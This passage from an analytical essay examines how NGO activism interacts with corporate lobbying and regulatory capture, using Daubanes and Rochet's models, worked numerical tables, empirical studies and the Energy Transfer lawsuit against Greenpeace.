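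These findings partly support Daubanes and Rochet. Campaigns six months before a meeting seem to have worked through withdrawn resolutions rather than votes, which suggests that companies often settle before a confrontation. But the model leaves out a new group's desire for attention and donations, which could lead it to target a famous company over a harmful one. Fioretti and colleagues found little sign of this. The size, news coverage and ratings of targeted companies did not change in any consistent way as groups gained experience. Their evidence of self-interest therefore concerns the timing of campaigns more than the choice of targets.

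The economists also found no meaningful change in the sales of targeted companies, so the fall at Shell's German petrol stations seems to have been exceptional. Campaigns were most effective at companies with moderately concentrated ownership, which the economists take as a sign that NGOs help shareholders act together. The harm h in the model may therefore come from investors more often than from customers.

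### Lawsuits against activists

Companies can also sue activists. The largest current case concerns the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which crosses the Missouri River upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation. Demonstrators in North Dakota protested in support of the tribe for months in 2016 and 2017. The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace. The company's lawyer accused Greenpeace of paying professional protesters, organizing training and sending equipment that demonstrators could use to lock themselves to machinery. Greenpeace replied that there was no evidence for these claims and that it had played little or no part in the protests, according to WTOP's *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026).

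In March 2025 a jury found three Greenpeace organisations liable and awarded Energy Transfer more than $660 million. The claims against Greenpeace International, the network's Dutch organisation, included defamation, conspiracy and wrongful interference with the company's business. Judge James Gion later cut the award to about $345 million and made it final in February 2026. On 2 November 2026 he rejected Greenpeace's argument that jurors had been biased and refused to order a new trial (Bismarck Source, *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit*, 2026). Greenpeace will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

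Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam under a new European Union directive against lawsuits that aim to silence critics. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that the group may not argue in Amsterdam that the North Dakota case was unfounded. It may still pursue matters that the North Dakota courts did not decide, including Energy Transfer's earlier federal lawsuit, which a court dismissed, according to National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026).

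In the model, the risk of being sued would raise γ, the cost of mobilizing. If γ doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example, the group's threshold would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. The group would then stop fewer than 1 per cent of good projects instead of 5, but only 19 per cent of bad ones instead of 50.

The outcome depends on what courts punish. If activists had to pay only for false statements they could have checked, they would have reason to improve their information, which would lower σ and help them choose better targets. If they risked ruin whenever a protest they supported got out of hand, they would have reason to avoid even well-founded campaigns. Greenpeace says Energy Transfer's suit is meant to intimidate critics, while the company says it is holding the group accountable for misinformation and violence.

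Greenpeace USA has reported cash and assets far below the $345 million award. If the judgment survives the appeal, it could end the organisation's other campaigns too, even those based on accurate information, rather than just gradually making them more expensive.

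## How the prospect of activism changes lobbying and regulation

An activist group can affect a company without campaigning against it. If a company expects opposition, official approval is worth less to it, so it has less reason to pay for lobbying. A regulator who expects opposition may also become stricter. Daubanes and Rochet study the company's reaction in their July 2016 working paper and the regulator's reaction mainly in their 2013 one.

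### What approval is worth

Without activists, the expected gain from lobbying is pH·vq, the probability that the project is bad multiplied by the profit. Now let ΦH be the probability that activists stop a bad project after the regulator has approved it. The company earns the profit only if they fail to, so lobbying pays if

(1 − ΦH)·pH·vq ≥ i(cH − v)/v.

The right-hand side, the cost of swaying the regulator, is the same as without activists. The regulator knows that an approved project may never go ahead, but that possibility reduces the project's expected profit and harm in equal proportion, so the bias needed to approve the bad project in the running example is still 0.8.

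If activists stop half of all bad projects, the expected gain from lobbying falls from 30 to 15. Lobbying costs 0.8i, so it is worthwhile only if i is at most 18.75, compared with 37.5 without activists. If i is 25, a company that would have spent 20 on lobbying without activists now spends nothing. The regulator then rejects the bad project, so the activists don't need to mobilize.

The size of the effect depends on how much activists can find out:

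| Opacity (σ) | Bad projects stopped | Expected gain from lobbying | Highest i at which lobbying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.97 | 50% | 15 | 18.75 |
| 1.5 | 23% | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 27 | 33.75 |
| No activists | 0% | 30 | 37.5 |

Lobbying is hardest to deter where influence is cheap. If i is 25, activists can deter it as long as σ is below about 1.26. If i is 10, σ has to be below about 0.67, so activists must be much better informed. Activists who fail to deter lobbying don't reduce it either. If i is 15 and σ is 1.5, the company spends 12 with or without them, because a smaller sum would not get the bad project approved.

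The condition probably understates the deterrent effect, because it leaves out a cost implied by the model's assumptions. Activists trust an approval only if the company hasn't lobbied. If it has lobbied, they also mistakenly stop about 5 per cent of good projects when σ is 0.97. This costs the company an expected 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 3.5, which reduces the gain from lobbying to 11.5 and the highest worthwhile i to about 14.4.

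A group also needs funding even if it deters lobbying so well that it never has to campaign. Daubanes and Rochet set the cost of entry at zero, and in their model a group watches an industry whenever the industry would otherwise lobby. A real group needs staff who can assess projects, and its donors may lose interest if they never see a campaign. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith found that younger groups raised more money when they campaigned around shareholder meetings, which suggests that deterrence without campaigns may be hard to finance.

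### What activists know about lobbying

Activists in the model judge an approval by how much the industry has spent on lobbying, so Daubanes and Rochet ask what would happen if a company already knew, when it lobbied, whether its project was good or bad.

If only companies with bad projects lobbied, activists would treat lobbying as proof of harm and stop those projects, so the companies would have wasted their money. Daubanes and Rochet conclude that companies would have to spend the same amount lobbying for good and bad projects, which they say makes the situation equivalent to their original model.

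That conclusion seems too quick. A company that knew its project was good could win approval without lobbying, and activists would trust the approval because nobody had paid for it. The company would have no reason to spend money on lobbying that made its project look bad. If activists could see exactly how much each company spent on lobbying for each project, no company would lobby.

A large company may lobby on many matters at once, and outsiders cannot easily tell from the disclosures that American law requires how much it spent on a particular approval. This makes it easier for companies to lobby for bad projects. It also means activists may distrust an honest approval because the company lobbied heavily on something else.

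### A regulator who wants to avoid a fight

In their 2013 paper, Daubanes and Rochet consider a regulator who must decide whether to order an oil company to dismantle an old platform. The company gains nothing from dismantling it and will do so only if forced. Everyone knows what the work would cost, but only the regulator can observe how much the public would benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismantling a platform costs the company 100. An unbiased regulator orders it if the public benefit is at least 100. A regulator who multiplies the company's cost by 1.8 orders it only if the benefit is at least 180, so the company leaves too many platforms in place.

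The legislature can reduce this problem by subsidizing the dismantling that the regulator orders. A captured regulator is more willing to give the order if the company pays less. But the taxes that fund the subsidy distort the economy. If each unit of subsidy costs society 1.2 units, a subsidy of 50 lowers the regulator's threshold from 180 to 150, and a full subsidy of 100 lowers it to 120.

Activists can also restrain the regulator. If it does not order the work, they may threaten the company with a loss of 100, which is just enough to make it dismantle the platform. Daubanes and Rochet assume that nobody can buy these activists off, and that preparing the threat is costly to society. If that cost is 20 and the activists have a 50 per cent chance of stepping in, a regulator who refuses to give the order spares the company only half the time. The other half of the time, the company dismantles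 the platform anyway and society also bears the cost of the conflict.

The regulator's threshold falls by the cost of the conflict multiplied by the odds that activists will step in. If the probability that they step in is 50 per cent, the odds are one to one, and without any subsidy the threshold falls from 180 to 160. The regulator then acts as if it counted each unit of the company's cost as 1.6 units instead of 1.8. At 80 per cent the odds are four to one, and the threshold falls to 100, the level an unbiased regulator would use. If activists were more likely than that to step in, the regulator would order work that cost more than it was worth.

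Daubanes and Rochet conclude that the legislature should never subsidize dismantling that activists have forced on a company. Such a subsidy would soften the consequences of leaving the decision to activists, so the regulator would have less reason to act first.

### Total capture and perfect information

The argument is simplest in the extreme case where the regulator cares only about the company and activists know the public benefit exactly. Without activists, the legislature would have to pay the whole cost of 100 to stop the regulator from objecting. The regulator would then be indifferent, and Daubanes and Rochet assume it would do what was best for society and order the work if the benefit was at least 120.

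Now suppose activists would force the company to dismantle any platform with a benefit of at least 90. The regulator can't spare the company the expense of dismantling these platforms, so it gives the order itself to avoid the conflict. The legislature pays no subsidy, and the activists never have to act.

The company now dismantles some platforms it should have left alone, those with benefits between 90 and 100. Society still gains overall. If every benefit between 0 and 200 is equally likely, average welfare per platform rises from 16 to about 25. Activism would lower average welfare only if activists were strict enough to act on benefits below 40.

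This result depends on the company paying 100 whether the regulator orders it to or activists pressure it to, so that a regulator devoted to the company loses nothing by giving the order. If the regulator gained even slightly from refusing, for example by keeping the company's goodwill, it would leave the activists to pressure the company.

Governments may also dislike giving in to activists more than they dislike conflict, as the British government seems to have done over the Brent Spar. Daubanes and Rochet's example of fracking fits the theory better. American regulators had controlled fracking very loosely, but after protests some states, including California and Alaska, were preparing stricter rules. The states may, however, have been responding to voters rather than trying to prevent a conflict between activists and companies.

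### Why well-informed activists may be less of a threat

Most of the 2013 paper assumes that activists learn nothing from the regulator's decision, but an appendix drops this assumption. If an expert regulator has not ordered the company to dismantle a platform, activists can infer that the benefit of dismantling it was below the regulator's threshold. They then lower their own estimate of the benefit and need a stronger signal before they act.

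Trusting the regulator's expertise helps activists avoid mistakes, but it also gives a biased regulator more freedom. If activists take its refusal to issue an order as a sign that none is needed, they become less likely to step in, so the regulator can refuse in more cases. This effect is limited because activists learn little from a refusal by a regulator that rarely orders anything. Activists still make the regulator stricter, but less so than if they ignored its decisions.

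Daubanes and Rochet later applied the idea of a conflict-averse regulator to their main model, in an extension that appears in both the 2016 paper and the online appendix to the 2019 article. The regulator now loses θ for each unit of mobilization, either because it cares about the waste or because the conflict hurts its reputation. To approve a bad project, it needs a bias of at least

(cH − v)/v + θη·ΦH/(1 − ΦH),

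where η is again the required mobilization divided by the company's profit. In the running example, let θ be 0.2, which means that the regulator counts exactly what the mobilization costs the activists. With ΦH at 0.5 and η at 2, the bias needed rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Lobbying then pays only if i is at most 12.5, instead of 18.75. The company has less to gain from an approval and must also pay more to get it.

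The 2013 paper mentions a related argument by Anthony Heyes and John Maxwell, which implies that activism may make an industry resist regulation less. A company has less reason to fight a public rule if activists would force it to change its conduct anyway.

### Lobbying and criticism from 2002 to 2014

In the online appendix to their 2019 article, Daubanes and Rochet look for signs of their theory in American data by comparing the federal lobbying of nine broad industries with the number of negative reports that NGOs published about companies in each industry. They took the reports from Covalence Ethical Quote, a corporate reputation database that contained 5,004 reports by 268 American NGOs about 738 American companies between 2002 and 2014. On average, an industry spent $268 million a year on lobbying and received 43 negative reports. The statistical analysis uses 108 observations, each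 for one industry in one year.

If activists respond to lobbying, criticism should increase when lobbying does. A $100 million rise in an industry's lobbying spending was associated with about 13 more negative reports in the same year, after controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. The previous year's rise had no statistically significant association with reports, so the figures don't show that lobbying came first. The same-year association is also modest. The nine industries together increased their lobbying spending by an average of $106 million a year, or about $12 million each, which corresponds to one or two extra reports for each industry.

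Some industries fit the theory less well than others. Health companies were among the biggest spenders on lobbying but were the subject of relatively few reports. Daubanes and Rochet suggest that outsiders may find the health industry hard to judge, and in their model opacity discourages activists. However, they do not measure opacity separately, so the same explanation could account for almost any industry that lobbied heavily and escaped criticism.

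In the second comparison, which concerns deterrence, fifty more negative reports in one year were associated with about $32 million less lobbying spending in the next, or 12 per cent of what an average industry spends on lobbying.

Daubanes and Rochet call both results only suggestive and say their appendix does not aim to establish causation. A bill that threatens an industry could lead companies to hire lobbyists and NGOs to publish criticism, without either group responding to the other. The negative relationship could also come from unrelated trends. Total lobbying rose from about $1.5 billion in 2002 to nearly $3 billion in 2010, while negative reports fell from 698 in 2003 to 218 in 2012. The analysis accounts for trends that all industries share, but not for industries whose lobbying grew unusually fast while their critics turned to other targets. Nine industries are also too few for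 a very reliable test of statistical significance.

The estimated fall in lobbying after more reports changed considerably between versions. The 2016 paper allowed for lasting differences between industries but not for changes common to all of them in a given year. It linked a $100 million rise in lobbying to 15 more reports, which is close to the published figure. But it linked 50 more reports to a $65 million fall in lobbying, and its own coefficient implies about $70 million. The published estimate is less than half of that. The two calculations differ in more than one way, since the later one also includes reports from the same year, but the evidence for deterrence clearly depends on the method of analysis.

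Both versions also include a graph of yearly totals in which lobbying falls as the previous year's reports increase. They give the correlation as 0.92, which should be -0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that move steadily in opposite directions will be strongly correlated.

### What boycotts do to a company's political access

Campaigns may also make it harder for a company to influence the government. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) examined boycotts of American companies and measured a company's standing with politicians by the share of its campaign contributions that they refunded, its invitations to testify in congressional hearings and the government contracts it received. They included only boycotts covered by at least one of six major American news outlets.

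Boycotted companies did worse on all three measures. Refunds almost doubled, and the lost government contracts were worth about $167 million in one quarter, McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton. Boycotts had larger effects when they attracted more news coverage or concerned an issue that was prominent at the time. Democrats accounted for most of the effect on campaign contributions. McDonnell thinks Republicans had less to fear because voters already expected them to be close to business.

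*Blacklisted Benefactors*, an earlier draft by McDonnell and Werner (2015), covers only campaign contributions, which companies make through political action committees. Boycotted companies gave less, and politicians refunded a larger share of what these companies gave. McDonnell and Werner attribute this to the risk that a visible connection with an unpopular company will hurt a politician's reputation. Politicians badly need campaign money, so even a modest increase in refunds suggests that they take this risk seriously.

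But a boycott may not always be the reason politicians avoid a company. Two of the draft's examples are BP after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and Goldman Sachs after a federal agency accused it of deceiving investors. Politicians had good reason to avoid both companies even without a boycott. Comparing boycotted companies with others may therefore overstate the effect of activism by including some of the damage done by the original scandal.

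If boycotts do reduce access, they raise i, which Daubanes and Rochet treat as fixed. A rise in i helps only if it is large enough to stop the lobbying. When activists stop half of all bad projects, a rise from 15 to 20 is enough, but a rise from 10 to 15 only makes the company spend 12 instead of 8 on lobbying.

None of the three measures shows what a regulator decided about a project. A 2013 study by Hiatt and Park, which McDonnell and Werner cite, comes closer. It found that protests made American regulators less likely to approve genetically modified plants, which supports the idea that regulators dislike conflict. But it also found that protests led regulators to rely more on outside signs of legitimacy, such as support from powerful companies in the industry, so a protest may hurt large companies with influential allies less than small ones.

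In *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2021) studied American electricity companies that had faced protests against nuclear power stations. They found that regulators afterwards set less favourable rates of return on the companies' assets, although the protesters had not asked for this. The effect was stronger where regulators sympathized with the protesters' views. The researchers argue that protests lead regulators to examine a company more closely and so discover more breaches of the rules. If so, activists also help regulators do their job. Daubanes and Rochet's model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the regulator already knows everything about the project.

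Companies can also respond to a loss of access by becoming more discreet. Brooks writes in *Q&A*, an article about Werner's research, that politicians back away from boycotted companies "at least publicly". McDonnell said in her interview that she and Werner were preparing a second study of this response. They expected boycotted companies to rely more on lobbying, which requires less disclosure than campaign contributions, and on personal donations by their managers. They were also examining whether these companies appointed politically connected people to their boards.

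That prediction conflicts with Daubanes and Rochet's data, in which more criticism is associated with less lobbying later. The two could be compatible if most critical reports never lead to a boycott, or if companies shift their influence into channels that lobbying records do not cover. Such a shift would weaken deterrence, because activists would find it harder to tell which approvals to distrust.

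## When activism raises social welfare and when it lowers it

Activists spend resources preparing for a fight even when they stop the right project, and they sometimes make a company abandon one that would have benefited society. In their July 2016 working paper, Daubanes and Rochet weigh these losses against the gains, using the same measure of welfare as before but subtracting what the activists spend on mobilizing. Whether activism raises welfare depends mainly on whether the company still finds lobbying worthwhile once it expects opposition.

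### Gains and losses with and without lobbying

If influence is too expensive for the company ever to lobby, the regulator approves only good projects, and welfare in the running example is 56 with or without activists. This assumes that activists recognize an honest approval. If they ignored it, each mistaken attack would lower welfare by the project's net benefit of 80 plus the 40 spent on mobilization, and with σ at 0.97 average welfare would fall to about 52.

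If the company would lobby only if there were no activists, their presence returns welfare to 56 without any conflict. Society avoids the expected loss of 24 from the bad project, and the company saves the 0.8i it would have spent on lobbying.

If the company lobbies regardless, activists change welfare by

pHΦH(cH − v − γηv)q − pLΦL(v − cL + γηv)q,

where ΦH and ΦL are the probabilities that they stop a bad project and a good one. Lobbying spending drops out because the company spends the same amount either way. With σ at 0.97, activists stop half of all bad projects, which prevents an expected loss of 12. They also stop good projects worth 2.8 and spend 7.4 on mobilizing. The net gain is only 1.8, and mobilizing uses up far more of the benefit than mistaken targets do.

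Daubanes and Rochet prove that activism raises welfare despite continued lobbying if mobilization is cheap and outsiders are well enough informed. Mobilization is cheap enough if γ is below (cH − v)/(ηv), which is 0.4 in the example. At 0.4, making a company drop a bad project would cost 80, exactly what society gains from stopping it. Opacity (σ) must also be below a limit, which falls as mobilization becomes more expensive. In the example, the limit is about 1.36 when γ is 0.2.

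Above that limit, activism lowers welfare, but only slightly. The loss never exceeds about 0.4, because a group with very poor information rarely acts. The group still participates because, by its own standards, it always does some good. When σ is 2, society loses 0.3, but a group that discounts profit by a fifth would value its own work at 0.5.

### How the value of activism depends on the cost of influence

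One might expect activists to matter most where regulators are easiest to capture. In the example, with σ at 0.97, this is not so:

| Cost of influence (i) | Welfare without activists | Welfare with activists | Value added by activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 37 | 2.4 | 56 | 53.6 |
| 25 | 12 | 56 | 44 |
| 20 | 16 | 56 | 40 |
| 10 | 24 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 28 | 29.8 | 1.8 |

Activists add nothing to social welfare when i is above 37.5, because the company would not lobby anyway. Just below that level they add 54, because their presence saves all the money the company would otherwise spend on lobbying, which is nearly its whole expected gain. This gain in welfare falls to 39 as i drops to 18.75, because the company would have spent less on lobbying. Below 18.75 the company lobbies despite the activists, and they add only about 1.8.

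If lobbying money were a transfer rather than a waste, activists would add 24 to social welfare wherever they deterred lobbying, whatever the lobbying cost. The sudden drop at 18.75 would remain. In a real industry, with many projects of different sizes and profitability, the drop would probably be gradual.

The table also separates the welfare that activists add from the total that society ends up with. Whether i is 40 or 37, welfare is 56 and an observer sees no lobbying, no bad project and no mobilization. Yet activists add nothing at 40 and almost 54 at 37. At an i of 10 they visibly stop half of all bad projects, but they add very little and leave society with less than half the welfare an honest regulator would have achieved. Counting the projects that groups stop is therefore a poor way to find out which groups are most useful.

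Daubanes and Rochet conclude that the rise of activism over the past few decades was good for society if opacity and mobilization costs fell far enough while regulators became more vulnerable. In the example, the required fall is large. If i dropped from 25 to 10 and σ stayed at 0.97, the value of activism would shrink from 44 to 1.8, and σ would have to fall below about 0.67 for activists to deter lobbying again. Daubanes and Rochet give examples of better information, such as a widely circulated 2011 essay in which the head of a NASA research institute alerted NGOs to the Keystone XL pipeline, but they do not measure how much opacity or mobilization costs changed.

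### Radicalism and overconfidence

When lobbying continues, poor information alone does not make activism harmful. A group with β at zero weighs profit and harm exactly as society does and pays for its own mobilization, so it acts only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. It will sometimes be wrong, but on average it raises welfare. Daubanes and Rochet state this result in the appendix to the 2016 paper. In the example, with σ at 2, such a group would stop 2 per cent of bad projects and 0.2 per cent of good ones, raising welfare by 0.06.

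A harmful group must therefore be radical or misjudge its evidence, and misjudgement can do far more damage. Suppose a group that is not radical takes every signal at face value, ignoring how unreliable it is and how common good projects are, and acts whenever the signal is above 1.4. With σ at 0.97, the group would lower welfare by 1.2 if lobbying continued. With σ at 2, it would stop 58 per cent of bad projects but also 27 per cent of good ones, and welfare would fall by 16.

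Radicalism also has a benefit that Daubanes and Rochet do not discuss but that follows from their formulas. A more radical group stops more bad projects, which makes lobbying less profitable. With σ at 0.97, the example gives these results:

| Radicalism (β) | Bad projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Effect on welfare if lobbying continues | Activists deter lobbying if i is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
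| 0 | 36% | 2% | +2.4 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5% | +1.8 | 18.75 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 9% | −0.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 15% | −4.0 | 10 |

Some radicalism is useful when it deters lobbying, but harmful otherwise. If i is 20, a group with no radicalism fails to deter lobbying and welfare is about 18, while a group with β = 0.2 deters it and welfare is 56. If i is 12, only the most radical group in the table deters lobbying. If i is 5, no group in the table does, and the most radical one reduces welfare from 28 to 24. Even when radicalism deters lobbying, it is useful only if the group leaves honest approvals alone, which a radical group may be the least willing to do.

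Daubanes and Rochet expect groups to become less radical over time. They argue that the most committed people join first and that groups competing for wider support must move closer to what the public wants. Their example is the Environmental Defense Fund, an American group founded in 1967 that hired economists in 1975 and has more than a million members. But one moderate group doesn't establish a trend, and competition for donors can also reward alarming claims.

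How radical an NGO is may also depend on who funds it. Heyes and Oestreich (2017) model a three-way contest in which the regulator pursues welfare and the NGO focuses more on environmental outcomes, and pose their question from an NGO donor's viewpoint. In the example above, even a donor who cared only about total welfare might fund a somewhat radical group, because it would deter more lobbying.

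The result for β at zero does not carry over to the 2019 article. In its online appendix, Daubanes and Rochet assume that activists ignore the company's profit altogether, as if β were 1, and still find that activism can raise welfare if it is cheap and well informed. With the running example's numbers, though, such a group would oppose every project without looking at any evidence.

### Comparing the remedies

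Activism is only one possible response to a captured regulator. A government can also make influence more expensive, force companies to disclose more or help activists organize. The baseline in the next table is i = 10 with no activists. Rows with activists use σ = 0.97 and γ = 0.2 unless they give another value.

| Change | Does lobbying continue? | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 24 |
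| Raise i to 20 | Yes | 16 |
| Raise i to 40 | No | 56 |
| Add activists | Yes | 26 |
| Add activists and raise i to 14 | Yes | 23 |
| Add activists and raise i to 20 | No | 56 |
| Add activists and reduce σ to 0.5 | No | 56 |
| Add activists and halve γ to 0.1 | Yes | 29 |
| Abolish the regulator and rely on activists | Nobody to lobby | 34 |

Raising the cost of influence, i, to 20 without activists lowers welfare, and activists alone help only a little. Doing both restores the best outcome, because activists who stop half of all bad projects also halve the cost of influence that a government has to reach. A reform too weak to work by itself, as Daubanes and Rochet believe the Dodd–Frank Act was, might therefore succeed in an industry with well-informed critics. But some reforms are too weak even with activists: raising i to 14 leaves society worse off than leaving it at 10.

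The last row is deduced from the formulas. Without a regulator, every project would go ahead unless activists stopped it, just as under a captured regulator, but the company would save its lobbying money. Welfare would therefore be higher than under a captured regulator whose industry lobbies despite the activists. If lobbying money were only a transfer, abolishing the regulator would have no advantage. In either case, welfare without a regulator (34) is far below welfare with a regulator that activists protect from capture (56), because that regulator can reject every bad project and approve every good one, which activists cannot do with noisy information.

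In their 2013 paper, Daubanes and Rochet also examine activists who act without a regulator. They find that allowing such activism raises welfare if it costs little, the activists are well informed, and their standards are close to the true social cost of what they demand. They regard activism as a complement to public regulation, and the numbers here support that view.

The table leaves out what the reforms would cost. Raising i might require higher salaries for officials, limits on their later employment or a larger agency. A government that could raise i to 40 cheaply would not need activists, so the argument for activism depends on that cost. Daubanes and Rochet do not say how far a well-designed agency could reduce the industry's influence.

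### More transparency

Better information looks like the most promising remedy in the table because it doesn't require changing the regulator. Daubanes and Rochet mention several disclosure campaigns. American environmentalists backed legislation requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to publish information about chemical emissions. In states that allow fracking, activists demanded, with some success, that companies disclose the fluids they inject underground.

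In the model, disclosure has no effect without activists, because the regulator already knows the harm. In practice, disclosure might also discipline the regulator. Daubanes and Rochet cite Landier and Thesmar (2011), who suggested that giving outsiders the financial data that regulators collect could improve the regulators' incentives.

A small step towards transparency may not help. If σ fell from 2.5 to 1.8 while lobbying continued, the loss from activism would grow from 0.2 to 0.4, because activists would know just enough to act more often. Companies with good projects, which activists attack most often at intermediate levels of opacity, would have reason to resist partial disclosure even though full disclosure would protect them.

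Publishing documents also does not necessarily lower σ, which in the model depends partly on how complex a project is and how expert the activists are. A small group may learn very little from a thousand pages of engineering data. Daubanes and Rochet point to Finance Watch, which researches financial regulation, as an example of an NGO that makes an industry easier to understand. In 2013 they also hoped that volunteer experts on the internet would study published data and share their assessments, much as volunteers write Wikipedia, but added that someone must be able to detect and remove inaccurate or biased assessments.

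Activists can also get at the facts by suing a company and asking a judge to make it reveal information it would otherwise keep private. Daubanes and Rochet suggest that an effective threat of such a lawsuit could prevent mistakes like the one over the Brent Spar, because the judge would examine the evidence before anyone forced the company to change its plans. This assumes that courts can resist the industry, which Glaeser and Shleifer doubted that American courts of a century earlier could do.

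### A formal role for activists

Governments could also make activism cheaper by including NGOs in the regulatory process. The former regulator Andrew Sheng proposed giving more power to the people an industry affects, to counterbalance the industry. Daubanes and Rochet interpret this as a lower γ. In the example, halving γ to 0.1 raises the net gain from activism from 1.8 to 4.9 when lobbying continues. It also reduces the cost of influence at which activists deter lobbying, from 18.75 to 14.2. If i is 10, lobbying still continues.

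An official role would also give companies more reason to buy a group's support, since agencies might trust its comments even more than those of the corporate-funded non-profits that Bertrand and colleagues studied. A company's competitors might also capture activists, which Daubanes and Rochet warned in 2013 would undermine the results of their paper. A rival's money would encourage a group to attack good projects.

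One safeguard is to certify activist groups, which can exclude those that serve as fronts for companies. According to Daubanes and Rochet, French legislation planned in 2013 would have required consumers to bring class actions through one of 16 officially recognized associations. But a government that had sided with the industry could refuse to certify its most troublesome critics. Public funding, such as the Dutch government's support for human-rights groups, carries a similar risk unless the funding body is independent.

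### Unelected activists

Activists are unelected and do not answer to a minister or a parliament. Shareholders can hire an external auditor to check on a company's managers and set the terms of the contract, but society has no such control over activists, as Daubanes and Rochet acknowledge. Their 2013 paper assumes that nobody can buy activists off. If that is true, a government also cannot bargain with a group that has chosen the wrong target.

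A partial reply is that activists cannot command anyone. Their threat works only if customers, investors or employees decide to join them, while a captured regulator approves harmful projects in the public's name without asking the public. This is a reasonable defence of boycotts but a weaker defence of their results. Customers often depend on the activists for their facts. Their influence also depends on how much they spend, so rich customers count for more than poor ones, and people who live near a hazardous plant may buy nothing from its owner and so have no purchases to withhold.

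French officials cited public opposition to justify banning the cultivation of genetically modified crops in 2014. Daubanes and Rochet note that the evidence of this opposition included opinion polls and activists' destruction of experimental fields. Polls give an elected government some reason to act, but the destruction of a field shows only that a few people feel strongly enough to break the law.

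Daubanes and Rochet write in the abstract of their 2019 article that their theory has implications for the "social legitimacy" of activism. Their criterion is whether activism makes society better off, which is useful because a group can fail it. But good results alone will not satisfy someone who objects to private groups making public decisions. A better defence for that person is that activists should use lawful persuasion, correct their errors and leave parliaments free to overrule them. For example, a law explicitly requiring deep-sea disposal would have prevented Shell from legally giving in to activists.

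Existing law handles this crudely. Calls for a boycott can violate rules against defamation, discrimination or refusing to deal with a company. After the wreck of the oil tanker Amoco Cadiz, the French consumer association UFC called for a boycott of Shell and had to pay a fine equal to Shell's estimated lost sales, according to Daubanes and Rochet. A fine based on lost sales punishes a group for being effective, whether or not its claims were accurate.

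The two economists want stronger legal protection for NGOs, above all in developing countries, where governments often ban them. Their model supports this less firmly than they suggest. If companies in such a country can influence officials very cheaply, activists in the example add almost nothing, and if companies disclose little, activists may do slight harm. Protection would be most valuable alongside better disclosure and a somewhat better regulator. There are also reasons outside the model to protect activists, such as freedom of speech.

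### More than one project and one group

In the model, there is only one project, and a company that abandons it does no further harm, but real companies can move the harm elsewhere. *The value of NGO activism* reports that companies cut their direct emissions after climate-related allegations but often shifted them to their supply chains. The study covered more than 1,200 allegations by 329 NGOs against 287 listed companies, according to The Star's *A hard look at partnerships* (2025). In the example, if half of a bad project moved to a supplier, the benefit of stopping it would fall from 80 to 40, equal to the cost of mobilization. Activists would then need to follow the project through the supply chain, where opacity is probably higher.

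There is usually more than one group. If σ were 0.97, two groups that received independent signals and acted separately would stop 75 per cent of bad projects and about 10 per cent of good ones. They would deter lobbying whenever i was above about 9.4, so at an i of 10 they could restore the ideal outcome when one group could not. If i were lower and lobbying continued, they might duplicate each other's mobilizations and reduce welfare by about 2. But groups often rely on the same leaked document or the same scientist, in which case a second group adds little independent information.

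Groups also choose among many targets. In *Local Global Watchdogs*, Koenig, Krautheim and colleagues model different NGOs campaigning against different companies over infringements along their international supply chains. They argue that the pattern of campaigns depends on where the targets do business. If so, a harmful project may escape attention because of the country it is in, while a less harmful one attracts a campaign.

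These complications change the numbers more than the basic argument. But the simple model cannot be used to estimate how much activism benefits a whole economy, because that depends on how often companies relocate harm and how groups divide their targets among themselves.

### Counting profit and harm equally

Daubanes and Rochet give a unit of profit the same weight as a unit of harm avoided, regardless of who receives it. They subtract any benefits to customers and workers from the external cost, so creating jobs or improving a product counts in a project's favor. But a gain of 100 for shareholders still cancels out a loss of 100 for the people who breathe a factory's smoke, even if the shareholders are much richer and never compensate anyone.

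The usual defence of weighting consumers' gains and profit equally is that governments can redistribute income through taxes, so regulators should pursue the largest total. This is less convincing when an industry has captured its regulator, because the industry may also have enough influence to block compensation. Daubanes and Rochet mention other models, by Baron and Myerson and by Baron and Besanko, in which the regulator and the legislature agree to value consumers' gains above profit.

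The choice of weights determines which activists count as radical, so people who agree on every fact about a campaign can still disagree about whether it did any good. If society valued each unit of profit at 0.8, a group with β at 0.2 would have exactly the same values as society. It could not lower expected welfare when lobbying continued, as long as it judged its evidence correctly. With σ at 2, the same mobilizations that cause a loss of 0.3 under equal weights would then bring a gain of 0.5.

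## How company concessions can delay or displace public rules

Daubanes and Rochet assume the law stays fixed while activists and companies fight over a project. In practice, a company that gives in may change what voters, officials and other companies want from the law. If its concession makes a public rule less likely, a successful campaign can leave the public with less protection than it would have had otherwise. The concession could also make a rule more likely, in which case the campaign has achieved more than a change at one company.

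A company forestalls regulation when it regulates itself to prevent or weaken a public rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) gives several examples. In 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives trading to try to head off legal restrictions. The technical director of an American association of appliance manufacturers said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

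### Who gains from self-regulation

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) compares industries with and without an active regulator. In its model, a company can restrict its own conduct and activists can start a boycott at any time. The regulator, if there is one, can impose the same restriction through a public rule. A public rule costs both the company and the regulator more than self-regulation, because the regulator has to monitor the company and the company has to deal with the paperwork.

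Without a regulator, the company does nothing unless activists threaten it. Activists have a reason to threaten a boycott only because the company can commit to better conduct. Otherwise, the boycott would achieve nothing. The ability to self-regulate therefore helps activists and hurts the company.

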